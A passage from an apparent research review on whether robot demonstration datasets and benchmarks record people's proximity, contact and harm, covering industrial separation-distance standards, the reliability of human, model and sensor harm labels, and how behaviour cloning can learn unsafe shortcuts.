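Khazatsky and colleagues designed DROID's recording protocol partly to prevent common mistakes such as "teleoperator in camera view". Keeping the operator out of view makes sense for training, because a policy could otherwise learn to take cues from the operator's posture, which would be missing once the policy controlled the arm. But the operators steered the arm with hand-held virtual-reality controllers, so they were probably in the same room. DROID may therefore contain 76,000 successful episodes with a person within a few metres of the arm, and none of its documented fields gives that person's position.

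Simulated scenes usually don't include people either. Fan and colleagues call theirs "human-free" and leave proximity to people for future work, because it needs extra signals and validated limits. Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *HARP-Bench* that most manipulation benchmarks assume only the robot changes the scene. Their benchmark has 37 tasks with an animated person, who might hand the robot an object, do part of the job, pick up something the robot needs or work nearby on something else.

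A policy trained on demonstrations without people in view has no examples of slowing down for a hand or waiting for someone to move. In an occupied home, it would receive images unlike any in its training data, so its behaviour would be hard to predict. Khazatsky and colleagues tested some of their policies in real households, but measured task performance, not behaviour around residents.

Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest the gap matters. They trained ACT, a fairly simple imitation-learning policy, separately on each of 25 tasks with no person present. It succeeded in 42% of rollouts when the room was empty and 14% when a simulated person did unrelated work nearby. Touching the person counted as failure, which may explain part of the drop. Training on demonstrations with people present raised the success rate near a person from 14% to 19%.

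Skill with objects doesn't seem to be enough to protect people. Zhou and colleagues also ran two scripted controllers that were given the exact position of every object. One hit the person in 30% of episodes. The other, which also received the person's pose and activity and updated goals, never did. Four trained policies hit the person in 10% to 21% of their rollouts, and π0, the most successful of them, had the second-highest collision rate.

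### Recordings with people in them

RH20T, by Fang, Fang and colleagues, is an exception among the large collections of human demonstrations because it includes episodes in which a person interferes with the robot's task, either by helping or by getting in the way. Its 0–9 rating has no entry for people, and the recorded signals don't include the distance between a person and the robot. But eight to ten calibrated cameras surround the robot and record depth, so a user could estimate the gap between a person's hand and the robot's arm. RH20T also pairs its robot recordings with videos of people doing the same tasks by hand, so a program that searched for people would find many of these videos too.

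In handover datasets, a person is close to the robot in every trial. *DexH2R* (2025) contains 4,282 trials in which 39 participants passed everyday objects to a robot hand. An operator steered the robot, so these are human demonstrations. Twelve cameras recorded each trial, and the dataset includes 3D annotations of the participant's hand and the object. A researcher could calculate from these how close the robot's fingers came to the participant's, if the robot's position is available in the same coordinates.

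Other handover datasets mostly label whether the exchange worked. The *Handover Failure Detection dataset* (2024) has 589 trials, and the robot gives the object in some and receives it in others. In Thoduka, Hochgeschwender and colleagues (2024), *A Multimodal Handover Failure Detection Dataset and Baselines*, the failures come from the participant's behaviour, such as ignoring the robot or not letting go of the object. If the gripper pinched someone's finger but still took the object, these categories would not record the injury.

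*Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a smaller collection, made because public data of this kind is scarce. Six people each handed a cup to a robot twelve times, and the robot later handed it back. The 72 recordings include video, joint torque and gripper position. The torque readings might show a hard bump, but they wouldn't show a close pass.

Recent recordings from homes, such as those in HIW-500, could show residents going about their day. But HIW-500's project page lists no field for people nearby, so a resident who walked past the robot would at most appear in the video.

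In RoboGrade, Navasardyan and colleagues label it as severe harm when the robot hits a person. They record the start time but not the force, the part of the body hit or the distance beforehand, so a brush against a sleeve gets the same label as a blow to the face. They exempt contact that the person starts, which is sensible for handovers, although a video may not show clearly who touched whom.

In the table, "visible" means that video may show the information but no documented field records it.

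| Dataset | Distance to the person | Person's speed | Contact with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | Operator deliberately out of view | Operator deliberately out of view | No documented label |
| RH20T, interference episodes | Could be estimated from depth | Could be estimated from depth | Visible, and possibly in the force readings |
| HIW-500 | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| *DexH2R* | Could be calculated from 3D annotations | Could be calculated from 3D annotations | Visible |
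| *Handover Failure Detection dataset* | Visible | Visible | Visible, with a label for the handover's outcome |
| RoboGrade | Visible | Visible | Labelled if the robot hits the person |
| HARP-Bench test rollouts | Measured at every step | Could be calculated from the simulation | Labelled |

The last row describes tests of policies and scripted controllers, not the benchmark's training data. Zhou and colleagues also generated 11,100 demonstrations, for which they list images, robot state, instructions and actions. They don't list the distance to the person, although their software can calculate it.

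### How industry measures a safe distance

Engineers who install robots in factories have had rules for robots that share a workspace with people since at least 2016, when the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 was published. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot applications, incorporated those rules. Under these rules, a robot can either keep far enough from people to stop in time, or touch them within limits on force and pressure.

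Under the distance method, the actual gap must never be smaller than the protective separation distance:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small industrial arm moving at up to 0.3 m/s near a person moving at up to 0.8 m/s. The arm takes 0.08 seconds to react and 0.15 seconds to stop. The braking distance below assumes the arm slows at a constant rate.

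| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops | 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.15) | 18.4 cm |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts braking | 0.3 × 0.08 | 2.4 cm |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.3 × 0.15 ÷ 2 | 2.3 cm |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | Given | 8 cm |
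| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | Given | 2 cm |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | Given | 2 cm |
| S_p | Required distance | Sum | About 35 cm |

More than half of the total comes from the person's movement, so the total depends heavily on the assumed speed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) quotes speeds of 1.6 m/s for someone walking and 2 m/s for a reaching hand from a related standard, ISO 13855. With the other values unchanged, the required distance would be about 53 cm at the walking speed and 63 cm at the reaching speed.

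The robot's speed matters too, because a slower robot needs less room to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the robot runs at full speed when nobody is near, slows gradually as a person approaches and stops if they enter an inner zone. A recorded gap of 20 cm could therefore be dangerous if the arm was moving but acceptable if it was stationary.

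A robot can't follow the distance rule throughout a handover, because its gripper and the person's hand have to meet, so limits on contact are more useful there. ISO/TS 15066 gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, and treats clamping, where the body part can't move away, separately from a brief impact. For clamping, the force limit is 140 N for the hands and fingers but only 65 N for the face. The limit for a brief impact on the hand is twice the clamping limit. Fan and colleagues' single limit of 200 N would be too high for a trapped finger, although their scenes contain no human fingers.

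According to Hartmann and colleagues, the separation formula is now in a binding annex of the 2025 standard. The body limits are unchanged and remain in an informative annex, but the main text refers to them and requires engineers to measure contact forces. Part 1 of the standard excludes consumer products for the home, so these numbers are useful for comparison with household recordings but aren't legally binding there.

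### The signals a dataset would need

Applying either method to a recording requires measurements of the person as well as the robot. The table compares these requirements with what DROID and RH20T contain.

| Signal | DROID | RH20T |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the nearest body part | Only if someone is in view | Could be estimated from depth for anyone in view |
| Speed of that body part | Only if someone is in view | Could be estimated from successive depth images |
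| Position and speed of the arm | Recorded | Position recorded, speed can be calculated |
| Robot's reaction time and stopping distance | Needs a data sheet or a test | Needs a data sheet or a test for each arm |
| Uncertainty in both positions | Has to be estimated | Has to be estimated |
| Contact force | Indirectly, from motor torque | Wrist force and torque |
| Contact area and body region | Only if visible | Only if visible |

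RH20T's depth images might not be frequent enough. At 10 images per second, a hand reaching at 2 m/s moves 20 cm between images, more than half of the 35 cm calculated above. Stopping distance is a particular problem for humanoids. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* explains that their stopping time depends on how they are balancing and where they are in a step, so engineers have to use the worst case they have measured. Analyzing recordings like HIW-500's would also require using the worst measured stopping time.

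More elaborate calculations need more data. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) presents a method that predicts the smallest gap at any moment during the stop, not just the gap when braking begins. The method also uses the person's acceleration, which is harder to estimate from video than position.

A simpler measure is easier to record, but users can't determine from it whether the robot kept a safe distance. Zhou and colleagues report the closest approach, the share of time within 10 cm and whether the robot touched the person. They say they chose the 10 cm threshold themselves rather than taking it from a standard. With their better-informed controller, the robot never touched the person, but its closest approach averaged 16 cm. Many of those episodes might violate the 35 cm requirement, unless the arm had slowed or stopped by then. If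 a dataset stored distance and both speeds at every step, users could apply whichever rule they preferred, including a near-miss band.

### An experiment with safer demonstrations

One experiment shows that how demonstrations account for people can affect the resulting policy. In *MobileH2R*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a mobile robot to take objects from people's hands. A planning program generated the demonstrations in simulation, using the exact current and upcoming positions of the person, hand and object.

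For safety, the planner checked for future collisions with the person, so that the robot didn't move into a space they were about to occupy. It also made the robot finish in front of the person, where they could see it, because a robot that reaches around someone from behind may frighten them even if it touches nothing.

Wang, Chen and colleagues removed each feature in turn, generated new demonstrations and trained a policy on them. The table shows how often the policies touched the person.

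| Demonstrations used for training | Human contact rate |
|---|---|
| Both safety features | 10.9% |
| No avoidance of future collisions | 16.1% |
| No constraint on the robot's final pose | 19.8% |

Without the look-ahead, contact rose by about half and the success rate fell by an average of 4 percentage points. Without the final-pose constraint, contact rose by about four-fifths and the success rate fell by an average of 8 points. Safety and success didn't conflict here, partly because any contact with the person counts as failure.

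The larger increase came from removing a rule about where the robot ends up. Labelling only the contacts in the demonstrations could have missed this difference, because a robot can reach around a person without touching them. The comparison doesn't show why the rule helped so much. The unconstrained demonstrations may have contained more contact, or they may have ended in awkward positions where a slightly inaccurate policy was more likely to bump into someone.

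Even with both safety features, the policy touched the person in about one handover in nine. These rates are for trained policies in simulation, and the demonstrations came from a planner, so the rates don't show how often human operators touch people.

### Privacy, consent and risk

Privacy is probably the best reason to keep people out of public datasets. A robot's cameras in a kitchen could record faces, children, visitors and the contents of a medicine shelf. DROID has an open licence, so anyone can copy it, and nobody could recall all the copies if a recording showed something private. This also makes consent difficult. An operator can sign a form, but a flatmate who walks through the room may not know the robot is recording, and may want the footage removed after strangers have already downloaded it.

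Wang, Chen and colleagues add the argument that training with real people is dangerous, costly and impossible to scale. That is a strong reason not to collect examples of robots hitting people, but a weak reason not to record distance, because operators often work near the robot anyway and measuring the distance doesn't bring them closer. The thousands of trials in DexH2R also suggest that teams can record close interaction on a useful scale, at least for one kind of task.

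Storing measurements instead of ordinary video removes some of the privacy problem. A skeleton track records the moving positions of a person's joints but not their face, although height and gait might still identify someone in a small household. For *HOH*, Wiederhold, Megyeri and colleagues recorded skeletons and depth while people passed objects to each other, and asked both people how comfortable the exchange was. No robot took part, but a robotics team could record the same things. Joints lie inside the body, so the distance from the gripper to a wrist joint is a few centimetres more than the distance to the skin.

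Depth images measure the gap to the skin or clothing directly and leave out colour. However, they still show a person's shape, and one camera can't capture a hand hidden behind the arm. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* combines tracked positions into a heatmap of where people tend to stand. A heatmap reveals very little about any one person, but it can't show a near-miss because it doesn't record where the arm was when someone stood in a given spot.

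Forces are also worth recording, because they would help distinguish a gentle handover from a hard pull and they reveal little about who someone is. *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers* (2023) measured grip and interaction forces between two people because public datasets lacked them.

These substitutes are better for checking safety than for training. A VLA that will encounter people through ordinary cameras probably needs to train on ordinary images of people, which a file of joint positions doesn't contain. Simulated people could help, since they raise no privacy concerns and the software tracks their exact positions. But they are often much more predictable than real people. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes tests with a hand that stays still, and Zhou and colleagues script when their animated person acts. The simulated clips from Wang, Xu and Huang end when the robot touches the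 person, so they can't show whether the robot would have backed off or kept pushing.

Training with simulated people has had mixed results on real robots. Policies from Wang, Chen and colleagues, trained entirely with simulated people, completed 43 of 60 handovers with real people. Zhou and colleagues tested a real arm on emptying a bin. Training with simulated people raised success from 13% to 33% when a person did part of the job, but success was zero with or without that training when the person got in the way. They didn't test the arm with someone working nearby because their equipment couldn't measure the distance between them precisely enough.

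Publishing video of residents is therefore much harder to justify than publishing distances. A good first step would be to record distances to operators, who have already agreed to take part. The controllers that steer an arm like DROID's also track the operator's hands, so calibrating them to the robot's coordinates might be enough to record the distance from hand to arm in every frame without showing anyone's face.

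## How reliably can people, models and sensors label harm?

No single source labels harm reliably. Vision-language models can now classify fairly well whether a robot finished its task, but the best one tested on RoboGrade correctly classified only about a third of the clips with severe harm. People seem to do better, though they overlook brief events and often disregard small ones. Force sensors measure forces that cameras can't show, but their readings don't identify what the robot hit.

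### Did the task succeed?

Success should be easier to judge than harm, because it often depends only on the final state. Navasardyan and colleagues tested whether 13 VLM-based detectors could tell if the robot had succeeded in each of FailBench's 2,197 attempts. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector recognises. The best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across the sources, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

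Accuracy can be misleading when most of the test clips are failures. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6%. But about 80% of the clips in that test were failures, so a model that always answered "failure" would have scored almost as well. On FailBench's balanced sample of the same data, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. All five specialised detectors scored below the general models they were trained from, though two did so by a tiny margin.

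The detectors did best when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, and worst when the outcome depended on contact. On REASSEMBLE's assembly tasks, none scored above 0.60. This is a particular problem for labelling demonstrations, because among sources with both successes and failures, the detectors' average scores were lowest on REASSEMBLE (0.52) and RH20T (0.57), the two with natural failures under human control.

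Simple remedies helped only slightly. A majority vote among the three strongest detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best detector alone. Cropping the video to the region that determines the outcome raised Gemini's score from 0.77 to 0.80. This corrected 223 judgments but made 160 correct ones wrong.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the written reasoning of another model, Gemma-4-31B, and found that it tended to label attempts as successes when the outcome was in doubt. In one recording, the gripper drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. The team read only a small share of the errors, so this doesn't show how common such mistakes are. But a labeller with this bias would let failed attempts into a training set as good examples.

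Newer models appear to be better at this. On RoboGrade, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 89.7% balanced accuracy on task completion. The clips and labels are different, so better models may not explain the whole gap. Assembly remains difficult. On clips from REASSEMBLE, every judge's overall quality score was off by an average of more than one point out of five.

### Finding false successes

A false success is an episode marked as a success although the task failed. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, tested whether a program could find such episodes from the recorded data. In a simulator of ALOHA, a two-armed robot, a script controlled the arms to transfer a cube or insert a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted and rotated the objects slightly and varied their friction, so that some attempts failed for physical reasons.

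A simple check on the joint movements decided whether to mark each attempt as a success, while the simulator recorded the true outcome. Bedi kept 500 marked successes for each task, but 238 of the cube transfers (47.6%) and 159 of the peg insertions (31.8%) had failed. These rates depend on the disturbances and on how lax the check was, so they don't estimate how many successes are false in real datasets. In DROID, for example, a person marked each attempt and would probably have noticed a cube in the wrong place.

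Bedi then trained two small classifiers to find the false successes. One used 39 statistics about how fast the joints moved. The other used the object's horizontal position, vertical position and apparent size in the final camera image.

| Task | False successes found from joint data | False successes found from the final image |
|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 97% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | 65% | 94% |

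For the peg, the joint-data classifier also rejected 19% of the real successes.

Bedi regards the joint-data results as upper bounds. Some of the differences in joint speed that separated real from false successes were only about a thousandth of the scale. A noiseless simulator can resolve differences that small, but a real robot's sensors probably can't. The script also steered toward the peg's true position, so its corrections revealed how far the peg had moved. The image results may also be optimistic, because the software found each object by its colour in clean simulated images. Final images also miss any harm that is no longer visible when the demonstration ends.

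### Models as judges of harm

Navasardyan and colleagues asked 11 VLMs to label the 2,301 real-robot clips in their RoboGrade benchmark for completion, harm and retries. Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall, but its balanced accuracy on harm severity was only 57.1%. Guessing among the three severity labels (none, minor and severe) would score about 33%.

Claude judged more than 93% of the harmless clips correctly, but only 34.1% of those with severe harm. Together with the average, these figures imply that it judged roughly 44% of the clips with minor harm correctly. To be counted as correct, a judge also had to time each harmful event to within about three seconds, so some of the errors may be wrong times or severities rather than complete misses.

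The results for individual events are similar. Claude found 47.6% of the harmful events in the reference labels, and 69.3% of the events it reported matched one of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash found fewer of the reference events (36.0%), but more of its reported events matched (75.8%). Claude probably missed some events because it received only 32 frames from each camera. In a one-minute recording, that is about one frame every two seconds, so a quick bump could easily fall between frames.

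Using several models doesn't solve the problem. The five strongest judges were all wrong about the same 63 of the 132 severe-harm clips, and a vote among them did worse on harm than Claude alone. Many of the difficult clips came from ARMBench, where the harm is usually a damaged package. Claude labelled 9 of the 48 severe-harm clips from that source correctly, and the open-weight model Qwen 3.8-27B got one right.

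These error rates would make it hard to search a mostly clean dataset. Suppose 50 of 1,000 demonstrations contain severe harm and the other 950 contain none. At its error rates, Claude would correctly label about 17 of the 50 and wrongly report harm in up to 66 of the 950. A reviewer who checked every recording Claude flagged would spend most of the time on harmless ones and could still miss many of the severe cases.

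Some developers select training data with reward models, which score how well a robot is doing. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained one on more than a million recordings to predict progress and success and to compare pairs of attempts. For an expert demonstration, the progress target rises in a straight line from the first frame to the last. If the operator knocks over a salt shaker halfway through, the target keeps rising, so this part of the training doesn't teach the model to lower its score.

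### How good are RoboGrade's reference labels?

GPT-6.1 Sol drafted RoboGrade's reference labels, and people checked only about half of the episodes. The results for Claude therefore measure its agreement with these labels, and some of its apparent errors may be correct answers. Navasardyan and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of the test because those models might label episodes in the same way as GPT-6.1 Sol.

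Reviewers examined 756 episodes that automatic checks had flagged as doubtful. Their final labels matched the model's initial labels in 73.2% of cases for completion, 82.4% for harm severity and 89.4% for retries. Harm labels seem more reliable than completion labels here, but the checks were better at finding doubtful completion labels, because comparing the model's two passes could reveal errors in completion labels but not in harm labels.

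The 82.4% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a labeller who always answered "no harm" would be right on about two-thirds of the benchmark's clips.

The reviewers checked 400 unflagged episodes and left every label unchanged in 90% of them. If the same rate holds for the 1,145 episodes that nobody reviewed, about 115 of those have at least one label that a reviewer would change. The true number could be higher, because the reviewers could see the model's labels and may have accepted some they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

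### Training a model to recognise drops and collisions

*SafeCasa* tests whether training on labelled accidents makes VLMs better at recognising them. The team first watched 100 rollouts of the GR00T N1.5 policy in RoboCasa-365's simulated kitchens. Most of the unsafe episodes involved a drop or a collision. The team divided these drops and collisions into four risk factors, then produced examples of each.

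| Hazard | Risk factor | How the team produced examples |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Early release | Made the gripper open too soon in a recorded demonstration |
| Drop | Unstable grasp | Altered the grasp so that the object slipped on the way |
| Collision | Obstacle in the arm's path | Placed an obstacle on the recorded path |
| Collision | Gripper hits the target object | Had people steer the robot in virtual reality |

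The *SafeCasa* dataset includes successes and failures for each hazard. Most of the safe successes are human demonstrations from RoboCasa-365. *SafeCasa* treats these as free of unsafe behaviour but doesn't describe checking them, so a few "safe" examples may contain bumps.

The team used 975 of these episodes for training and 140 for testing. A second test set contains 249 rollouts of GR00T N1.5. The accidents in this set were not staged, and people supplied the safety labels.

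A program uses the simulator's records to label the onset frame, where the unsafe behaviour begins, in each unsafe episode. For an early release, it looks for a rapid fall after the object has risen 5 cm and places the onset two steps before the fall. If it finds no fall, it uses the moment the object reached 5 cm. Some labels could therefore be far from the true onset, and the team doesn't report how often the program used this default.

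The next table shows how well several models recognised unsafe episodes. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe episodes a model found with the share of its alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | F1 on staged and human-steered episodes | F1 on policy rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after training | 68 | 57 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, before training | 60 | 51 |
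| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, after training | 75 | 55 |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 61 | 54 |
| GPT-5-mini, no extra training | 58 | 56 |

Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B identified none of the unsafe episodes. It still labelled 67% of the rollouts correctly, because two-thirds of them were safe. Training helped both models considerably on episodes like those they had trained on, but on the rollouts the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than GPT-5-mini, which had no extra training. The trained models may have learned partly to recognise signs of the team's edits, such as an obstacle in an unusual place, which would be missing from natural accidents.

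Even these scores may overstate how well the models would find accidents in unlabelled data. The models received 16 moments from each episode, and for unsafe test episodes the team chose moments around the start of the accident, which someone searching unlabelled data wouldn't know.

The results for onset frames have the same problem. After training, LLaVA's top four predictions included the right moment almost 90% of the time on the first test set and nearly 100% on the rollouts. But those four predictions came from 16 moments that the team had already centred on the event, and the top prediction alone was much less reliable.

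### When people and simulator checks disagree

*SafeCasa* also reports "substantial disagreement" between human annotators and safety signals calculated from the simulator's record of the robot's movements. In its example, the images clearly show a collision that isn't apparent from the robot's trajectory. The paper gives neither a figure for the disagreement nor a list of cases, so we can't tell whether one side made mistakes or the two used different definitions of "unsafe".

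Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement in *SafeStage*. They built 97 simulated tasks, each with an unsafe shortcut. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can with a bottle standing on it. With ordinary instructions, about 71% of the policies' successes were unsafe, a higher share than in benchmarks that weren't designed around such shortcuts.

People reviewed 240 of the rollouts without seeing the software's results. They agreed with 95.8% of the violations the software reported, and the software flagged 98.8% of the rollouts they judged unsafe. The reviewers knew the safety rule for each task, which probably explains much of the agreement, since "Did the robot move the can before the bottle?" is much easier to answer than "Was this safe?" The software also had direct access to contacts and object positions, which a trajectory alone doesn't provide. Luo and colleagues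 still caution that brief contacts and small clearance violations are hard to see in video.

### What people overlook

Two annotators labelled 600 SafeCasa rollouts and set aside 80 as unclear, for reasons such as very light contact, a fall from just above the counter or more than one accident. In the rest, they judged 41 of 399 successes unsafe, or about 10%. Fan and colleagues' monitor flagged 38% to 56% of successes as unsafe in the same set of simulated kitchens. The policies and tasks differed, but part of the gap is probably due to the monitor also counting excessive force and tilt, while the annotators looked for visible drops and collisions.

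The two annotators worked on different tasks, so their agreement can't be measured. Other studies report good agreement, but on overall quality rather than harm. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded successful episodes as high, medium or low quality. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 85%. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored each episode from 1 to 10, and each expert's ranking correlated at 0.91 on average with that of the other nine.

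People who give an episode the same grade may not agree on whether it involved harm. In one of the engineers' tasks, a medium-quality episode could include one collision or one drop. The experts in *Eval-Actions* also considered smoothness and efficiency, and put task completion first in ambiguous cases. Two people could therefore give an episode the same score, one because the robot bumped something and the other because it hesitated.

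Comparing recordings in pairs has a similar weakness. In a test for RoboGrade, two annotators judged 200 pairs of attempts at the same task and agreed on the better attempt 88% of the time. Navasardyan and colleagues examined cases where the annotators' choices conflicted with RoboGrade's quality score and found that the annotators had sometimes overlooked brief retries or harmful events.

People may also notice an event and decide that it doesn't matter. In RoboArena, evaluators sometimes judged two successful rollouts to be equally good. These pairs tied 83% of the time on a score based on progress alone, but only 35% of the time on RoboGrade's score, which deducts points for harm and retries. Retries and minor harm explained most of the gap, so the evaluators often gave such events little weight. Their preferences are reasonable evidence of which policy worked better, but an equal rating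 doesn't show that both rollouts were free of accidents.

None of these studies measures how often two people, working independently, mark the same harmful events in human demonstrations.

### What video hides

Even a careful viewer can't label what the cameras don't show. Wang and colleagues' TouchSafeBench simulates a robot and a person sharing rooms. They asked one expert and several vision-language models to sort short clips from it into three categories: safe operation, collision with the surroundings and collision with the person. With all camera views, the expert averaged 74 out of 100 across the categories, and the best model averaged 56.

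The expert's score fell to 58 with only the cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head. The score for collisions with the surroundings fell from 60 to 34. No camera showed the robot's whole body, and light contact left no visible trace. The expert completed the two conditions in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the difference.

With all the views, the expert wrongly predicted a collision in 22% of the near-miss clips, while GPT-5.5 did so in 74%. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a robot moving among people. When asked whether the robot was currently within 1 m of a person, it was right 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. A model like this couldn't reliably distinguish a near-miss from a collision or a comfortable distance.

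Force is also difficult to judge from images. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (Tristram, Killeen and Navab, 2026) tested 13 vision and robot models by training a small program to estimate force from each model's internal features. The data came from RH20T and from Hoi!, in which people open drawers and doors with a gripper that measures force. With most models' features, the program could detect when contact occurred but not how hard it was. The best model's features accounted for at most 17% of the variation in contact force. On Hoi!, most of the estimates were worse than guessing the average contact force every time. Labels made from video may therefore identify a touch, but they can't reliably distinguish a gentle touch from one that exceeds a 200 N limit.

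Models also often fail to locate contact. *RoboInF* (2026) compares automatic annotations with a simulator's contact records. One AI annotator, Astra, correctly identified whether there was contact in 98.3% of the frames where it answered yes or no. But it gave a position in only 113 of the 1,129 frames with contact, although the contact was outside the picture in 73 of the 1,129.

Labels can also be poorly timed. In the same comparison, RoboInter's annotations of first contact were off by an average of 1.3 seconds, partly because they mark contact during manipulation, which can come after the first touch. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 65 cm in that time. A label that far off could point a user searching for accidental bumps to the wrong event.

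### What sensors add

Touch data helps software detect when contact starts, but in one test the software still missed almost a third of these moments. *TacClaw-Infinity* (2026) presents a dataset of demonstrations with touch data and tests a program that divides recordings into phases. Adding the touch data raised the share of contact starts that the program found from 58.6% to 68.0%.

A force sensor at the wrist can measure a hard impact, but the reading doesn't identify what the robot hit. A jolt could come from knocking a glass or from setting a cup down as intended. The sensor also misses contact farther up the arm, because it measures only the load beyond the wrist. Torque sensors in the joints may register an elbow hitting a shelf, but software has to separate the impact from the arm's normal movement.

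Simulator monitors avoid many of these problems, but they rely on exact object positions and contacts that recordings from real robots lack. They also detect only the events their rules cover.

The table gives the likely result for four events.

| Event | Person watching video | VLM | Wrist force sensor | Simulator monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm topples a salt shaker in full view | Usually noticed | Often missed or mistimed | Perhaps a small jolt | Found if a rule covers toppling |
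| The gripper presses too hard on a shelf that doesn't move | Probably missed | Probably missed | Measured | Found if the simulated force is accurate |
| The elbow taps a glass that the arm hides from the camera | Missed | Missed | Not measured | Found if a rule covers contact |
| The arm passes 4 mm from a glass | Hard to judge | Unreliable | Nothing to measure | Found if a rule covers clearance |

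Combining sources covers some of these gaps. *MAIA* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes 2,852 real episodes of tasks such as inserting and wiping. Each task has clean human demonstrations, human demonstrations with anomalies and policy rollouts. Annotators used video and force readings, taken 120 times per second, to mark every frame as normal or anomalous. They labelled the interaction separately from the outcome, so a successful episode can contain an anomaly followed by a recovery.

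An anomaly in this dataset is a departure from how the interaction should go, such as a part jamming, so it isn't necessarily harmful. Several annotators cross-checked the labels, but Qiao and colleagues don't report how often they agreed. The same method could work for harm in RH20T, which has both video and wrist force data. Software could pick out sudden jolts, and a person could watch a few seconds around each one to see what the robot hit. This would be much faster than watching every episode, but it would miss close passes without contact and any harm too gentle for the wrist sensor to detect.

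## Do policies learn unsafe behaviour from demonstrations that lack safety labels?

Policies can learn unsafe behaviour from demonstrations that lack safety labels. In simulation, policies trained on people's unfiltered demonstrations often finished the task but damaged something, and policies trained on safer demonstrations did so much less often. Policies can also cause harm for reasons other than copying. In another simulated experiment, even policies trained on the best-rated episodes caused harm in about 30% of their rollouts.

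### What the training objective leaves out

Behaviour cloning adjusts a policy so that it gives a high probability to whatever the operator did. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the usual objective as minimising the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. With a weight for each episode, the quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

L = −Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Here oₜ is the robot's observation at step t of episode i, aₜ is the operator's action, and π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy gives that action. The weight wᵢ sets how much the episode counts.

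Keeping the successes and dropping the failures in effect gives every success a weight of 1 and every failure a weight of 0. A clean run and an unsafe success then influence the policy equally. The formula has no term for contact force, displaced objects or tilted cups, which Fan and colleagues suggest is one reason successful policies are so often unsafe.

Suppose 100 invented demonstrations all end with the cup on the shelf. In 60 of them the arm goes well around a glass, and in the other 40 it takes a shorter route and brushes the glass, which stays upright. If p is the probability that the policy takes the short route, the loss for that choice is

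−[60 log(1 − p) + 40 log p]

The loss is smallest at p = 0.4, so the policy with the lowest loss brushes the glass 40% of the time. A policy that took the short route only 10% of the time would be safer, but its loss would be 98 instead of 67. Recording more demonstrations wouldn't help if the operators kept their habits, because 40% of the demonstrations would still take the short route.

If training gives a weight of 1 only to episodes that succeeded without the arm touching anything it shouldn't have, and 0 to the rest, the 40 short routes drop out and the loss is smallest at p = 0. The dataset is also smaller, which may make the policy less skilled. If the labellers notice only half of the brushes, 20 of the remaining 80 demonstrations take the short route and p is 25%. If the arm had missed the glass by 4 mm instead of brushing it, a contact label would not remove any of the short routes.

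Real policies don't reproduce these shares exactly. Some predict a single action and minimise the squared error, which makes them average the demonstrations. If half the operators pass 10 cm to the left of a glass and half pass 10 cm to the right, the average path goes through the glass, although no demonstration touched it. According to *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), generative policies learn a distribution over actions instead, so they can keep the two routes separate.

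### A damage score for simulated homes

*OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) tested whether policies learn damaging behaviour from human demonstrations. Its software gives the robot and each tracked object a health of 100, then subtracts any damage at every step. If an object has several parts, its health is that of its most damaged part.

For mechanical damage, the software first calculates a load from the contact forces:

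load = αF∥ + βF⊥

damage = Λ × max(load − limit, 0)

F∥ is the force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in a knock or a fall. F⊥ is the remaining force, as when a gripper squeezes an object that can't move. α and β set how sensitive the object is to each kind of force, and Λ sets how quickly it loses health above its limit.

A wineglass has α = 1, a limit of 15 N and Λ = 100. A 16 N knock exceeds that limit by 1 N, and the glass loses all its health in a single step. The same knock does not damage the coffee cup, which has a limit of 150 N. The knock would pass the 200 N force rule in Fan and colleagues' benchmark in both cases, so a score that depends on the object can detect harm that a single limit misses.

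Heat and liquid work in a similar way. The robot loses one point per step for each degree above 40. A laptop loses five points per step for each simulated particle of liquid touching it beyond the first 20. Only one of the two simulators the team used can model these hazards.

The team's hand-set values only approximate how real objects break, so the score is better for comparing two runs than for predicting whether a particular glass would survive. The score also doesn't record near-misses.

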